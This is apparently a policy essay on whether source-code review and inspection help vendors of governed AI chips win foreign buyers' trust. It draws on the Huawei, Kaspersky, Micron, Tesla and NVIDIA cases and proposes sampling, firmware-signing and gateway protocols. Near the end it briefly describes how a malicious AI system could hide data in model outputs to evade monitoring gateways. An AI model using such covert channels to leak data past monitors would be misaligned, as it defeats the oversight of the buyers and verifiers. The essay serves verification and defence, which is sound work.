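Vendors worry first that competitors will learn from their firmware, which can reveal how a chip schedules work, saves power or gets around faults in its circuits. One aim of the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. is to reduce "competitive objections" to sharing source code. The objection seems weaker for the root of trust, since AMD and NVIDIA develop that component, Caliptra, together despite competing fiercely. It is stronger for the firmware that manages performance, where a confidential review may be the most a vendor will accept.

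Some of the code may also belong to other companies, as it did at Huawei, and a vendor cannot publish code it only licenses. A new project can avoid this by requiring open components from the start. For an existing chip, the vendor would have to renegotiate contracts or rewrite parts of the firmware, which could take longer than the chip stays on sale.

Maintenance is a lesser obstacle. NVIDIA's GSP firmware has no stable interface, so it changes along with the driver, and outside developers would struggle to keep up. But a vendor can publish a snapshot of the code with each release, as NVIDIA does for its kernel modules, without accepting changes from outsiders or promising to support modified versions. An inspector would need only a complete snapshot that matches the shipped binary.

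Whether publication improves security is harder to settle. It would help attackers find flaws, especially now that they can use AI. Defenders of openness reply that skilled attackers can already work from the binaries, and that secrecy mainly keeps out the people who would report a flaw. Closed products do have serious flaws. In February 2026, AMD (2026) disclosed vulnerabilities in its server processors that its own staff and outside auditors had found, including one that could let a privileged attacker switch on a debugging interface. Because private audits also find real problems, a vendor could reasonably start with a closed review, fix the flaws it finds and then publish.

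The vendor of a governed chip could let foreign buyers read and rebuild the control firmware without letting them remove the control, because the chip would still accept only signed firmware. An American official might object that publishing the code for a location check would show smugglers how to defeat it, but a sound check would depend on secret keys inside the chip, which the vendor would not publish. A check that smugglers could defeat by reading its code would be a poor one even if the code were unpublished, because a determined smuggler could recover the same information from the binary.

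## What governments decided after inspection was offered

Closed reviews and published firmware help a vendor win back foreign buyers only if those buyers act on what inspectors find. Governments have had to decide whether to do so for telecoms equipment, antivirus software, memory chips and cars. Most of their restrictions followed new sanctions, a war or a trade dispute, without any new published finding about the product. A few decisions matched the findings, with governments restricting products after bad results or relaxing restrictions after good ones.

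### Britain limited Huawei, then removed it

By the end of 2019, British inspectors had spent nine years examining Huawei's products, and their oversight board had twice said it could give only limited assurance. On 28 January 2020, the government nevertheless allowed Huawei to supply up to 35 percent of the less sensitive equipment in new networks. The National Cyber Security Centre thought operators who used more than that could cut back to the limit within three years.

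The bad findings had some influence on this decision. Huawei's low engineering quality and opaque processes were among the NCSC's reasons for calling it a high-risk vendor, and the cap applied only to such vendors. But the agency also cited Huawei's large market share, Chinese law and Chinese cyber attacks on Britain, so the cap might have applied to Huawei even if its code had been flawless.

The United States had lobbied Britain for a full ban on Huawei, and 38 Conservative members of Parliament rebelled in support of one in March 2020. On 14 July the British government changed its policy. It banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and required them to remove what they already had by the end of 2027.

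The NCSC's published summary of the analysis behind its new advice is almost entirely about American sanctions. The first round, in May 2019, had not changed the agency's view. In most cases, those rules covered a foreign-made product only if more than 25 percent of it was American. Huawei had also stockpiled parts, and its chip subsidiary HiSilicon could design replacements for many of the American ones.

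The rule of May 2020 closed both escape routes. It applied however little American technology a product contained, and it covered chips that Huawei had designed itself if a supplier made them with American tools. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses such tools, HiSilicon could no longer get its own designs made. The NCSC expected the shortage to reach Huawei's customers within three to 12 months and considered four ways the company might respond:

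- It could break American law, which Huawei ruled out and Britain would not have accepted.
- It could redesign its products around standard processors from other companies.
- It could build chips without American technology, a job the agency would normally expect to take decades.
- It could wait for Washington to relax the sanctions, which the agency thought unlikely.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wrote that Huawei's record in software engineering, as seen in past inspections, gave it no confidence that the company could fit new processors into old designs safely. The agency might have given a vendor with a better record the benefit of the doubt. The inspectors would also have had to examine design tools that nobody outside Huawei had seen, and the agency doubted that they could recruit enough people to do it.

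The sanctions were probably not a cover story for a backdoor that Britain preferred not to disclose, because the NCSC would hardly have recommended leaving Huawei equipment in place if it had just found a backdoor in it. The agency continued to support the use of Huawei equipment already in British networks, including 5G equipment, and even equipment that operators were about to install. It also advised against removing Huawei from all fixed and mobile networks, because replacing so much in a short time would be "perilous" for their security and resilience.

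The NCSC made another exception for fibre broadband because Nokia was the only established alternative to Huawei. It had the same doubts about Huawei's new fibre equipment as about its new 5G equipment, and wrote that in "almost any other circumstance" it would have recommended excluding the fibre equipment too. The availability of alternatives also affects buyers of AI chips. A government with no good substitute for NVIDIA may keep buying after a bad report, while one with a domestic supplier can act on a mild suspicion.

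Ministers went further than this analysis required when they ordered operators to remove 5G equipment that the NCSC was still willing to oversee. The sanctions had not made the older equipment any less safe. Pressure from Washington and from Conservative members of Parliament probably partly explains why ministers went further. Their order was still compatible with the agency's warning against rapid, complete removal, because removing equipment from 5G alone over seven years is much less disruptive. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the decisions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

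### Kaspersky offered its code to governments that were worried about Russia

In July 2017 Eugene Kaspersky, the founder of the antivirus company, offered to show its source code to American officials. In September the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. The department cited Russian laws that could compel the company to help the state, and some Kaspersky officials' ties to Russian intelligence. It did not claim to have found malicious code. Congress added its own ban in December, and a federal appeals court upheld that ban the following year as a preventive measure.

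The government may have had secret evidence. In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find classified files on the home computer of a National Security Agency contractor. Kaspersky replied that its program had picked up the files because they contained malicious code, and that the company had deleted them. Antivirus programs routinely send suspicious files to their makers, so even if the American account is true, a source code review might have found only a normal feature. The dispute was over who saw the files afterwards.

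European institutions disagreed about Kaspersky. In June 2018 the European Parliament passed a resolution describing the company's products as confirmed to be malicious. The next year the European Commission said it had no evidence of any problem with them. By then Kaspersky had opened its first transparency centre, in Zurich.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) changed its position on 15 March 2022, 19 days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and advised users to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. It reasoned that antivirus software has extensive access to a computer and keeps an encrypted connection to its maker that users cannot check. The BSI warned that a Russian company might attack its customers willingly or under compulsion, or that others could use its systems to do so without its knowledge. Kaspersky said the warning was political and not based on a technical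 assessment. German courts refused to suspend the warning.

In March 2022, Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, warned against using Kaspersky's antivirus software, although the software was essentially the same as in January and officials could still arrange to see the source code in Zurich. The BSI issued the warning because Russia had become more likely to use the company against Germany. Since only that likelihood had changed, the case is a fairly clean test of whether offering inspection is enough to secure a government's trust.

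The wider American ban of 2024 also rested on Russia's power over Kaspersky, and the Commerce Department had rejected the safeguards the company proposed. Kaspersky had to stop new sales on 20 July and software updates on 29 September. Without updates, the product would gradually become useless. An American official had in effect done to Kaspersky's customers what buyers of governed chips fear Washington might do to them.

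Kaspersky has published audits of its internal controls, but not the results of any source code review that visitors completed. Officials could therefore reject its offer of inspection without having to rebut a favourable result.

### Germany found no proof against Huawei and restricted it anyway

Germany's treatment of Huawei began much as Britain's did. In late 2018 Arne Schönbohm, president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, told Der Spiegel that a decision as serious as a ban required proof and that his agency had none. Its experts had examined Huawei products from around the world and visited the company's new laboratory in Bonn. German operators kept building 5G networks with Huawei equipment for the next few years.

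Under a law passed in 2021, officials no longer needed to find a technical flaw to prohibit a critical component. The interior ministry could prohibit critical components from an untrustworthy manufacturer, and could consider whether a foreign government controlled that manufacturer.

In July 2024 Germany's interior minister, Nancy Faeser, announced agreements with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica. The operators would remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and replace the two companies' software for managing the rest of the network by the end of 2029. Faeser cited the dangers of espionage, sabotage and dependence on China. Huawei objected that nobody had produced evidence against its technology.

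Germany let operators keep Huawei's antennas and much of its other radio hardware, so its policy ended up closer to Britain's policy of January 2020 than to the one Britain adopted that July. It focused on the systems that someone could use to disrupt the whole network. That is a sensible response to a suspected kill switch that inspectors can neither find nor rule out, but it works only if the management software can be separated from the hardware. An NVIDIA accelerator does not allow this separation, because it runs only NVIDIA's own management firmware.

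The European Union has moved more slowly than its strictest members. In January 2020 it agreed on common measures for 5G security that left decisions about particular vendors to national governments. By June 2023 only ten of the 27 members had used their powers to restrict high-risk suppliers, and the Commission declared that Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than their competitors. In January 2026 the Commission proposed to make restrictions compulsory. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove a supplier's key components once the EU had listed it as high risk.

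The countries that restricted Huawei least had the same access to its Brussels centre as those that restricted it most. Their decisions more plausibly differed because of cost, relations with China and how much Huawei equipment their operators already owned than because of anything visitors read at the centre.

### Two Chinese reviews with opposite results

China has reviewed American products too, and its case against the memory chip maker Micron is the closest precedent for NVIDIA's. The Cyberspace Administration of China opened a security review of Micron's products on 31 March 2023 and announced the result on 21 May. It said the products had "relatively serious" security problems that endangered the country's critical information infrastructure, and told operators of that infrastructure to stop buying them.

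This restriction is one of the few that a government officially based on a finding about the product. But the announcement was a few sentences long and did not identify a product, a flaw or a test, so nobody outside could check the finding or repair the problem. The US Commerce Department said the restrictions had no basis in fact.

The timing is also suspicious. The review began less than six months after the United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China, and the result came out on the last day of a G7 summit where American allies were discussing how to resist Chinese economic pressure. Targeting memory chips was also fairly painless for China, because Chinese buyers could turn to Samsung, SK Hynix or domestic producers. This doesn't prove that Micron's chips were sound, but without technical details, the finding should barely change an outsider's opinion of them.

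Tesla, by contrast, said that local authorities in China had lifted their restrictions on its cars after the cars passed tests under the country's data rules. Chinese military sites and some government compounds had barred the cars since 2021 because of their cameras. On 28 April 2024, China's car industry association and its national computer emergency centre announced that 76 models from six manufacturers had passed the tests. Tesla was the only foreign-owned company among the six. In July, the Model Y appeared on a government purchasing list in Jiangsu province.

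The testers checked whether a car disguised the faces of people outside it, left recording inside the cabin off by default, processed cabin data in the car, and gave its occupants clear notice of what it collected. Tesla had also stored its Chinese data in Shanghai since 2021. The testers' checks had a definite end, unlike a search for backdoors, so a company could know in advance what it had to do to pass.

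Politics also played a part in this decision. Elon Musk met Premier Li Qiang in Beijing on the day the results came out, and Tesla's Shanghai factory is a large employer and exporter. The tests may have given officials a respectable way to do what they already wanted. That would still help a vendor, because officials who want to approve a product usually need something to show their critics.

### Review as the price of entry

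Some governments have treated source code review as a routine condition of sale. Reuters reported in 2017 that Cisco, IBM and SAP had let Russian authorities inspect the code of security products, including firewalls, in secure rooms before the products went on sale there. Symantec stopped cooperating because it thought one of the testing labs was too close to the Russian state, and accepted that it would lose some business. The government's decision did depend on inspection here, at least in that vendors who refused it could not sell the product.

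China gained access to Windows source code in 2003 through Microsoft's Government Security Program, and its ministries went on using the software for many years. But in 2014 the central government's purchasing agency excluded Windows 8 from new computers. Microsoft and a Chinese state-owned partner then produced a special edition of Windows 10 that let officials use their own encryption and control updates. China's customs service was among the first users, in 2017. Giving officials this control seems to have achieved more than further inspection of the code would have.

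The arrangement did not protect Microsoft from industrial policy. In March 2024 the Financial Times reported on new guidelines that steered government agencies away from Windows and from Intel and AMD processors. A state testing centre had published a list of "safe and reliable" processors and operating systems, all of them Chinese. Applicants had to submit their code and development documents, but the most important criterion was how much of the work they had done in China, which an American company could not satisfy by being more transparent.

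### What China asked of NVIDIA

The regulator that ruled against Micron also summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025 over fears that somebody could track H20 chips and turn them off remotely, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited the American calls for location tracking and claimed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. The regulator did not name the experts or mention any test of an H20.

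China's cyberspace regulator told NVIDIA to explain the alleged security risks of its H20 chips and submit supporting materials, which Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) calls "relevant proof materials". Neither account specifies whether that meant source code, circuit designs or a written assurance, or what would count as proof. Unlike Tesla, which had a checklist to pass, NVIDIA had to satisfy the regulator that the alleged risks did not exist.

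About three weeks later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "put to rest" the idea of backdoors in the H20. He hoped that its response to the Chinese government "will be sufficient", according to Fortune (2025). In its blog post denying backdoors and kill switches, NVIDIA did not offer anyone a review of its code. The regulator has not published NVIDIA's answer, a technical assessment or a verdict. The regulator's engineers may have examined the chip in private, but nobody has reported that they did.

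Chinese officials discouraged purchases before any result was public. By 12 August they had sent notices advising a range of companies to avoid the H20, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The advice was strongest for government and national security work, which is where a country that sincerely feared a kill switch would begin. The Financial Times reported that officials were also reacting to Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, who had said on television that America wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to its technology, a remark senior Chinese officials found insulting.

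In September the restrictions spread to a chip that the regulator had not publicly accused of anything. The regulator told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that also runs AI models, and to cancel their orders (Bloomberg, *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses*, 2025). Several of them had planned to buy tens of thousands. The Financial Times at first described the order as covering all of NVIDIA's AI chips but later removed the word "all", according to a Bloomberg correction. Days earlier, China had found NVIDIA in violation of its antitrust law (Gordon, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, 2025), so the company was under pressure from more than one agency.

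### How far domestic chips explain China's decisions

Chinese regulators had prepared for the September order by asking Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu how their processors compared with the ones NVIDIA could sell in China. They concluded that the domestic chips were as good or better, according to Techzine's *China bans big tech companies from buying Nvidia chips*. The article quotes an industry insider who described a "top-level consensus" that domestic supply would be enough. The comparison measured performance, which does not show whether a chip contains a backdoor.

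In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Early-stage projects had to remove foreign chips they had already installed. The order covered every foreign vendor, so it could not have depended on what anyone found in the H20.

The H200, which is far more powerful than the H20, was another test. The United States allowed NVIDIA to sell it to approved Chinese customers from late 2025, and by May 2026 had cleared ten companies to buy it. China then limited imports by granting licences case by case, and the first deliveries arrived only in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

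By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to the Reuters account in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The Information had earlier reported that China would probably approve fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted companies to use the H200 for training AI models and to prefer Chinese processors for inference (running finished models).

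The simplest explanation for that division is that Chinese chips could already handle inference but could not yet match the H200 for training. Fear of a kill switch also fits, because an interrupted training run can resume from a saved copy, whereas a shutdown during inference would cut off services people were using. Fear of spying does not explain it as well. A chip that trains a model handles the company's most valuable secrets, including the model itself, so a government worried mainly about espionage would have kept American chips away from training. AsiaOne attributes the import limits to Beijing's reluctance to depend on American technology, which covers both industrial policy and fear of being cut off.

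Chinese companies do not appear to share the regulator's concern, or at least it has not stopped them from ordering. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered over three million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, worth more than $35 billion, according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). NVIDIA warned that it might deliver only 5 to 10 percent of what customers requested.

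These orders came 13 months after the regulator made some of the same companies cancel orders for a similar product. No review published in the meantime had cleared NVIDIA of hiding anything. Beijing may not let the cards in, but the buyers still ordered millions of them.

On 17 November 2026 NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company would stop shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, to China. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's forecasts no longer include revenue from them. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter. That is about 2 percent of NVIDIA's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter. With so little revenue left to protect, NVIDIA has less commercial reason to open its firmware to Chinese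 inspectors than it had in 2025.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Inspection available | Published result | Decision | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Huawei, January 2020 | Evaluation centre in Banbury | Serious defects, not attributed to the Chinese state | Limited role | Limits make the risk manageable |
| Britain and Huawei, July 2020 | The same centre | No new finding of a backdoor | No new 5G equipment, removal by the end of 2027 | US sanctions make future products too hard to assess |
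| US and Kaspersky, 2017 | Source code offered | None | Removal from federal agencies | Russian law and ties to Russian intelligence |
| Germany and Kaspersky, 2022 | Transparency centres | None | Warning to replace the software | War, and Russia's power over the company |
| US and Kaspersky, 2024 | Transparency centres, further safeguards offered | No source code review published | Ban on sales and updates | Russian jurisdiction |
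| Germany and Huawei, 2024 | Laboratory in Bonn | No proof of wrongdoing, as of 2018 | Removal from the 5G core and management systems | Espionage, sabotage and dependence |
| China and Micron, 2023 | Government security review | "Relatively serious" problems, no details | Purchase ban for critical infrastructure | Security of that infrastructure |
| China and Tesla, 2024 | Tests under data rules | Passed | Local restrictions lifted, according to Tesla | Compliance with the rules |
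| Russia and Western security software, to 2017 | Source code review | None | Sale allowed after approval | Search for hidden functions |
| China and NVIDIA, 2025–26 | Explanations and materials demanded | None | H20 discouraged, limited H200 imports | Backdoor risk for the summons, none published for the import limits |

Micron is the only company in the table that lost business because of an officially announced finding about its product, and China published almost nothing to support that finding. When access followed a review, as with Tesla and the security software sold in Russia, the government already wanted the product and had told the vendor what to submit. These cases suggest inspection can remove an obstacle to a purchase that officials favour, but seldom persuades officials who have decided that the vendor's home government is the problem.

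Ten decisions are too few to support more than a tentative conclusion, and they are not independent. Germany knew what Britain and the United States had done about Huawei, and two companies account for six of the ten. The sample probably also makes inspection look less useful than it is, because reporters cover disputes but not quiet approvals. Some of the 40 or more members of Microsoft's programme may have kept using Windows partly because of what they read, but they have not said so.

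American or German agencies may have had secret evidence about Kaspersky or Huawei that they could not publish without exposing a source. If so, their decisions were based on findings. But a government can also claim to have secret evidence when it has none. Nearly every case also involves both security and trade. Restricting Huawei helped Nokia and Ericsson, and restricting NVIDIA helps Huawei, so the official reason may not be the deciding one.

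### What other buyers have asked for

India has gone furthest in demanding source code. Since April 2025, manufacturers of internet-connected security cameras have had to submit their hardware, software and source code to government-approved laboratories before selling new models in India. Officials were worried about Chinese spying, but the rule applies to every manufacturer, and Reuters reported that companies from several countries had warned of delays. In January 2026, Reuters reported that India was considering a similar demand for smartphones, which the government denied. Neither measure covers AI accelerators. India can tolerate delays to cameras, which many companies make, much more easily than delays to advanced GPUs.

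In the Gulf, buyers have given most of the publicly announced assurances to the US government. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised large sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment to gain access to American technology. Humain has also arranged to buy chips from AMD and Qualcomm. Using several vendors protects it against a fault or a backdoor in one company's product, but all three are subject to American export law.

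European governments have asked for documents and control more often than for code. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, requires manufacturers of digital products to keep technical records, including a list of software components, and lets authorities demand to see them. Such a list would show a foreign inspector which other companies' code was in a chip's firmware, but not what the code did.

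A Lithuanian law that came into force in May 2025 bars Chinese manufacturers from remotely accessing the control systems of solar, wind and storage sites above 100 kilowatts. The law removes the connection a manufacturer would use to trigger a kill switch hidden in an inverter, so officials did not have to prove that one existed. The owner of an AI data centre could also block outside connections, but would then need another way to prove the chips' location if a licence required it.

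## What a credible inspection of governed AI chips would require

A buyer and a seller of governed AI chips could agree on the checks before the sale, to avoid NVIDIA's position in China, where the regulator never said publicly what would count as proof. Researchers have worked out many parts of such checks, but mainly for treaties in which rival states would check how each other's data centres use AI. Those proposals usually treat the data centre's owner as the suspect, whereas a foreign buyer distrusts the chip and its makers. Some of the proposals would therefore need changes, and one would make the buyer's problem worse.

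### A small component that both sides can read

Few buyers could inspect a whole accelerator, so several proposals put the control in a small separate processor with a published design. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper on monitoring large AI training runs, a transparent design would let verifiers who distrust the designer confirm that the design contains no backdoors. They would check, for example, that nobody can change the identity number burned into the chip and that the chip starts only signed firmware. The paper leaves attacks during manufacturing unsolved.

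Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe three ways to agree on such a processor:

- The parties review an existing design, and its designers justify each choice. This is quick, but companies usually build commercial security chips in a hurry and for milder threats.
- The parties design a new processor together. A deliberate weakness is harder to slip in, because somebody has to defend the choice that creates it.
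- Two rival blocs each supply a processor built to the same specification, and the device locks if their outputs differ. The authors suggest that this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 percent of the cost of the chip.

The paired processors would stop either bloc from using a backdoor to get around the rules. But either bloc could lock the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer, so the device would have two kill switches. A reviewed or jointly designed processor is better for a buyer who fears a kill switch.

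Inspectors also have to confirm that the published component controls the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy while other circuits control the chip.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends that neutral third-party authorities carry out the inspections, with the closest scrutiny for the chips where an attack would do most harm. For a single sale, the buyer and seller could each name a laboratory and let the two laboratories choose a third. Nuclear inspections, where the host's representatives accompany the inspectors throughout, offer a precedent for handling the remaining distrust.

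### How many chips to destroy

Neither side must be able to predict or steer which chips are sampled. The seller registers the serial number of every chip. The two sides then select chips with a coin-flip protocol, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses to generate random numbers for network equipment. Each side picks a secret number and gives the other a hash of it, and then both reveal their numbers. If the buyer picked 4,812 and the seller 9,377, the sum is 14,189, and dropping the ten-thousands digit selects chip 4,189. Neither side could have aimed for that chip, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's.

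If someone has altered a share f of the chips, one random draw misses the altered ones with probability 1 − f. With perfect examination, n draws therefore find at least one with this probability:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table shows how many chips inspectors need for a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one. The prices are based on $30,000 per chip, a figure Baker and colleagues use for NVIDIA's H100.

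| Altered chips in a shipment of 10,000 | Chips to examine | Value of chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | $30,000 |
| 1,000 | 29 | $870,000 |
| 100 | 299 | $9 million |
| 10 | 2,995 | $90 million |

The formula slightly overstates the sample needed from a small batch, because inspectors never draw the same chip twice. In a shipment of 10,000 with 100 altered chips, inspecting about 294 would be enough. Sampling works well against an attacker who wants to shut down a large part of the data centre, since that takes many altered chips, but it works poorly against spying, since one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model, as Aarne and Petrie note.

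A function that the seller built into every chip will be in the first chip sampled, so destroying another 298 would not help. The seller's layout will contain the function too, so comparing the chip with the layout will not expose it. The inspectors need a reference design they can trust, which means tracing the layout back to a circuit description they have read.

Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to make that link. Inspectors can reconstruct the circuit from images of the chip, or they can rerun the design software and check whether it produces the same layout. The software can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design and may not give the same result twice. Both methods should be much easier for a small governing processor than for the whole accelerator.

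Even then, a laboratory might want more than one chip to work faster. Inspectors normally remove and photograph a chip's layers one at a time. Baker and colleagues propose grinding many copies down to different layers and photographing them at the same time. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so the fastest version would use up about 100 chips for one complete picture.

Inspectors also miss some altered chips. If they recognise an altered chip with probability d, and their misses are independent, f in the formula becomes f × d. With 1 percent of chips altered and d at 0.5, the required sample grows from 299 to 598. For an alteration that uses lookalike cells, d may be so close to zero that no sample is large enough.

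The parties could measure d by testing the inspectors. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on a Flashbots forum, considers mixing modified chips into the batch to see whether the inspectors flag them. Making altered versions of an advanced chip would be expensive. Secretly changing the design files, as Thorben Moos did in the German study, would be a cheaper test.

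Aarne and Petrie would test about one in every 1,000 finished devices. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices in a large production run, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them. At that rate, inspectors would test only ten chips from a shipment of 10,000, and if 1 percent were altered, they would have a less than 10 percent chance of finding one. Aarne and Petrie would also assign finished devices to customers at random, so that someone who had compromised a batch could not predictably buy all of it. Random assignment would make one buyer's chips representative of another's, so ten buyers of the same model could improve their chances of detecting alterations by testing 30 chips each and sharing the results.

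American export policy could prevent this kind of pooling by making a foreign buyer's chips a separate product, in which case the seller would know where they are going. NVIDIA made the H20 specifically for China, and the June draft of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department require different mechanisms in different regions.

### Firmware with more than one approval

After delivery, the vendor normally decides alone which firmware updates a chip will accept. Baker and colleagues suggest that an untrusted vendor could hand this authority to a chosen verifier by revoking its own key. Inspectors would need to check that the chip's circuits enforce the revocation and that the permanent boot code doesn't accept any spare key.

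In a sale of governed chips, the buyer and seller could each hold a key, with both signatures required for a firmware update. A buyer that refuses to sign an ordinary repair mainly harms its own machines. But a buyer who planned to resell the chips illegally would have a reason to block a repair to the location check. The parties could let the neutral laboratory settle disputes about that part of the firmware, once it has rebuilt the update and confirmed what the update changes.

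Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar system for international rules, in which several approvers, or a supermajority of them, must agree on each update. Updates would also have limited lifetimes, with a baseline set of rules to fall back on. A buyer should check what happens when an update expires, because a chip that stops until somebody signs a new update has a kill switch, while one that returns to its baseline rules keeps working.

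Using a control can also require approval from several parties. Some proposed chips work only with a current licence from an outside authority. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which a known set of the data centre's own chips issues the licences. The outside party would monitor those chips' communications, giving it "visibility but not veto power". This is probably the most attractive arrangement in the literature for a foreign buyer, because Washington could learn that chips had gone missing but could not turn off the rest by withholding licences.

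### What the buyer's network can stop

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for every cable that connects an AI data centre to the outside world. It handles outgoing traffic as follows:

1. It overwrites the parts of a message that could carry hidden data, such as padding, with zeros or with numbers from the coin-flip protocol.
2. It holds messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no signal.
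3. It sends an outside verifier a hash of the contents, and the verifier can later ask the owner for the matching data.
4. Passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre, let each side watch what the other's equipment sends.

The gateway contains no processor that both sides must trust. The team has not yet built a demonstration device, but estimates that one would cost about a few months' pay for a small group of engineers, plus a comparatively small amount for parts.

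A foreign buyer needs something simpler, because it owns the gateway and only wants to restrict the chips. It could block everything except customers' traffic and fixed-length location messages. This would stop a chip from sending undeclared reports to its vendor over the network, and stop the vendor from sending an obvious command back.

The fixed schedule would interfere with a location check that measures response time. Holding a reply for 10 milliseconds, for example, makes the chip look up to 1,000 kilometres further away. The American side could not just subtract the holding time, because a smuggler could overstate it to make a distant chip appear close. Location messages would need a separate path that bypasses the buffer.

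Hidden messages in customers' traffic are harder to stop. A language model's output can vary slightly for the same request, and a malicious system could encode data in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) could still escape after checks. For 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that is about 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 accelerators would need about 46 days. These figures assume the worst case, in which the attacker controls every output, but a patient spy could make do with a much lower rate.

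The gateway also does not limit hidden messages coming in. A few unusual words might be enough to trigger a kill switch, and an attacker could type them into a chatbot as an ordinary customer. The gateway covers only the cables, so the buyer still has to look for radios that could send data out.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes giving up on chips that rival states can both trust. It treats any chip made abroad as untrusted "even if inspected" and relies on splitters, one-way links and guards to control where data goes. Its main evidence is that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The proposed system is meant to cost less than 10 percent as much as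 the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and to take weeks or months to deploy.

This argument is strong on spying and false records but much weaker for a buyer who fears a shutdown. Splitters and one-way links can keep a compromised chip from leaking data, but they cannot keep it working after a hidden timer runs out. That buyer still has to inspect the silicon, or at least buy from more than one vendor.

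### A shipment of 10,000 accelerators

Suppose that a data centre outside the United States orders 10,000 accelerators for $300 million. Each has a declared location check that answers timed messages from the seller's servers. The seller, the buyer and a laboratory that both accept could divide the work like this:

| Stage | Seller | Buyer | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | Registers serial numbers, and supplies the design and source code of the governing component | Approves a written description of the check and everyone who can trigger it | Reviews the design and rebuilds the firmware |
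| On arrival | Takes part in the draw and watches the examination | Takes part in the draw and hands over 299 chips | Examines the chips and accounts for their remains |
| At installation | Confirms that every chip answers the location check | Tests for radio signals and sets up the gateway | Compares the firmware on the chips with its own build |
| After each update | Supplies the source code and signs | Tries the update on isolated machines and signs | Rebuilds the update and reports what changed |

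The written description comes first because the laboratory will test the chips against it. It should state what a location message contains, how often the chip responds and, most importantly, what happens when a chip fails the check. A mistaken or malicious failure does limited damage if it only produces a report, but if it slows or stops the chip, the buyer needs to know who can cause a failure.

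The parties draw the sample after delivery so that it also covers tampering during shipping. They cannot photograph 299 complete accelerators, since one microscope would need about three and a half years for each at the pace of the German study. They could photograph just the governing component of each. If that component covered one square millimetre, imaging it would take roughly 36 hours, and ten microscopes could photograph all 299 in about six weeks. Current chips have finer features than the one in that study, so six weeks is probably optimistic. The laboratory could also take a few whole accelerators apart, but it would detect changes outside the governing component much less reliably.

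During installation the buyer compares every type of circuit board with the seller's parts list and runs some servers in a shielded room. Cankaya would also keep sensors in the building to detect suspicious radio or sound emissions. At Cankaya's cost target, the whole network system would add less than $30 million to this order, and ideally less than $3 million.

Later inspections can be lighter. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice visits at random times, in which inspectors name chips by their identifiers and check those for tampering. American auditors can use the same sampling formula to look for missing chips. If 1 percent of a shipment has disappeared, asking to see 299 randomly chosen chips gives them a 95 percent chance of noticing, without destroying any chips.

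### Fears that inspection would not remove

If all this works, the buyer is well protected against an undeclared radio, an unannounced change to the firmware and widespread tampering with the shipment. Protection against a function hidden in the original design is only as good as the design review.

Even after an inspection, the seller can use a declared control as the contract allows. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes circuits that check licences with public key cryptography and use fresh random numbers to prevent reuse of old licences. A perfect inspection of such a chip would confirm that the buyer cannot run it without the licence issuer's continued consent. If the United States put the buyer's country under export controls and deactivated the chips there, as O'Gara and colleagues envisage, the control would be working as intended.

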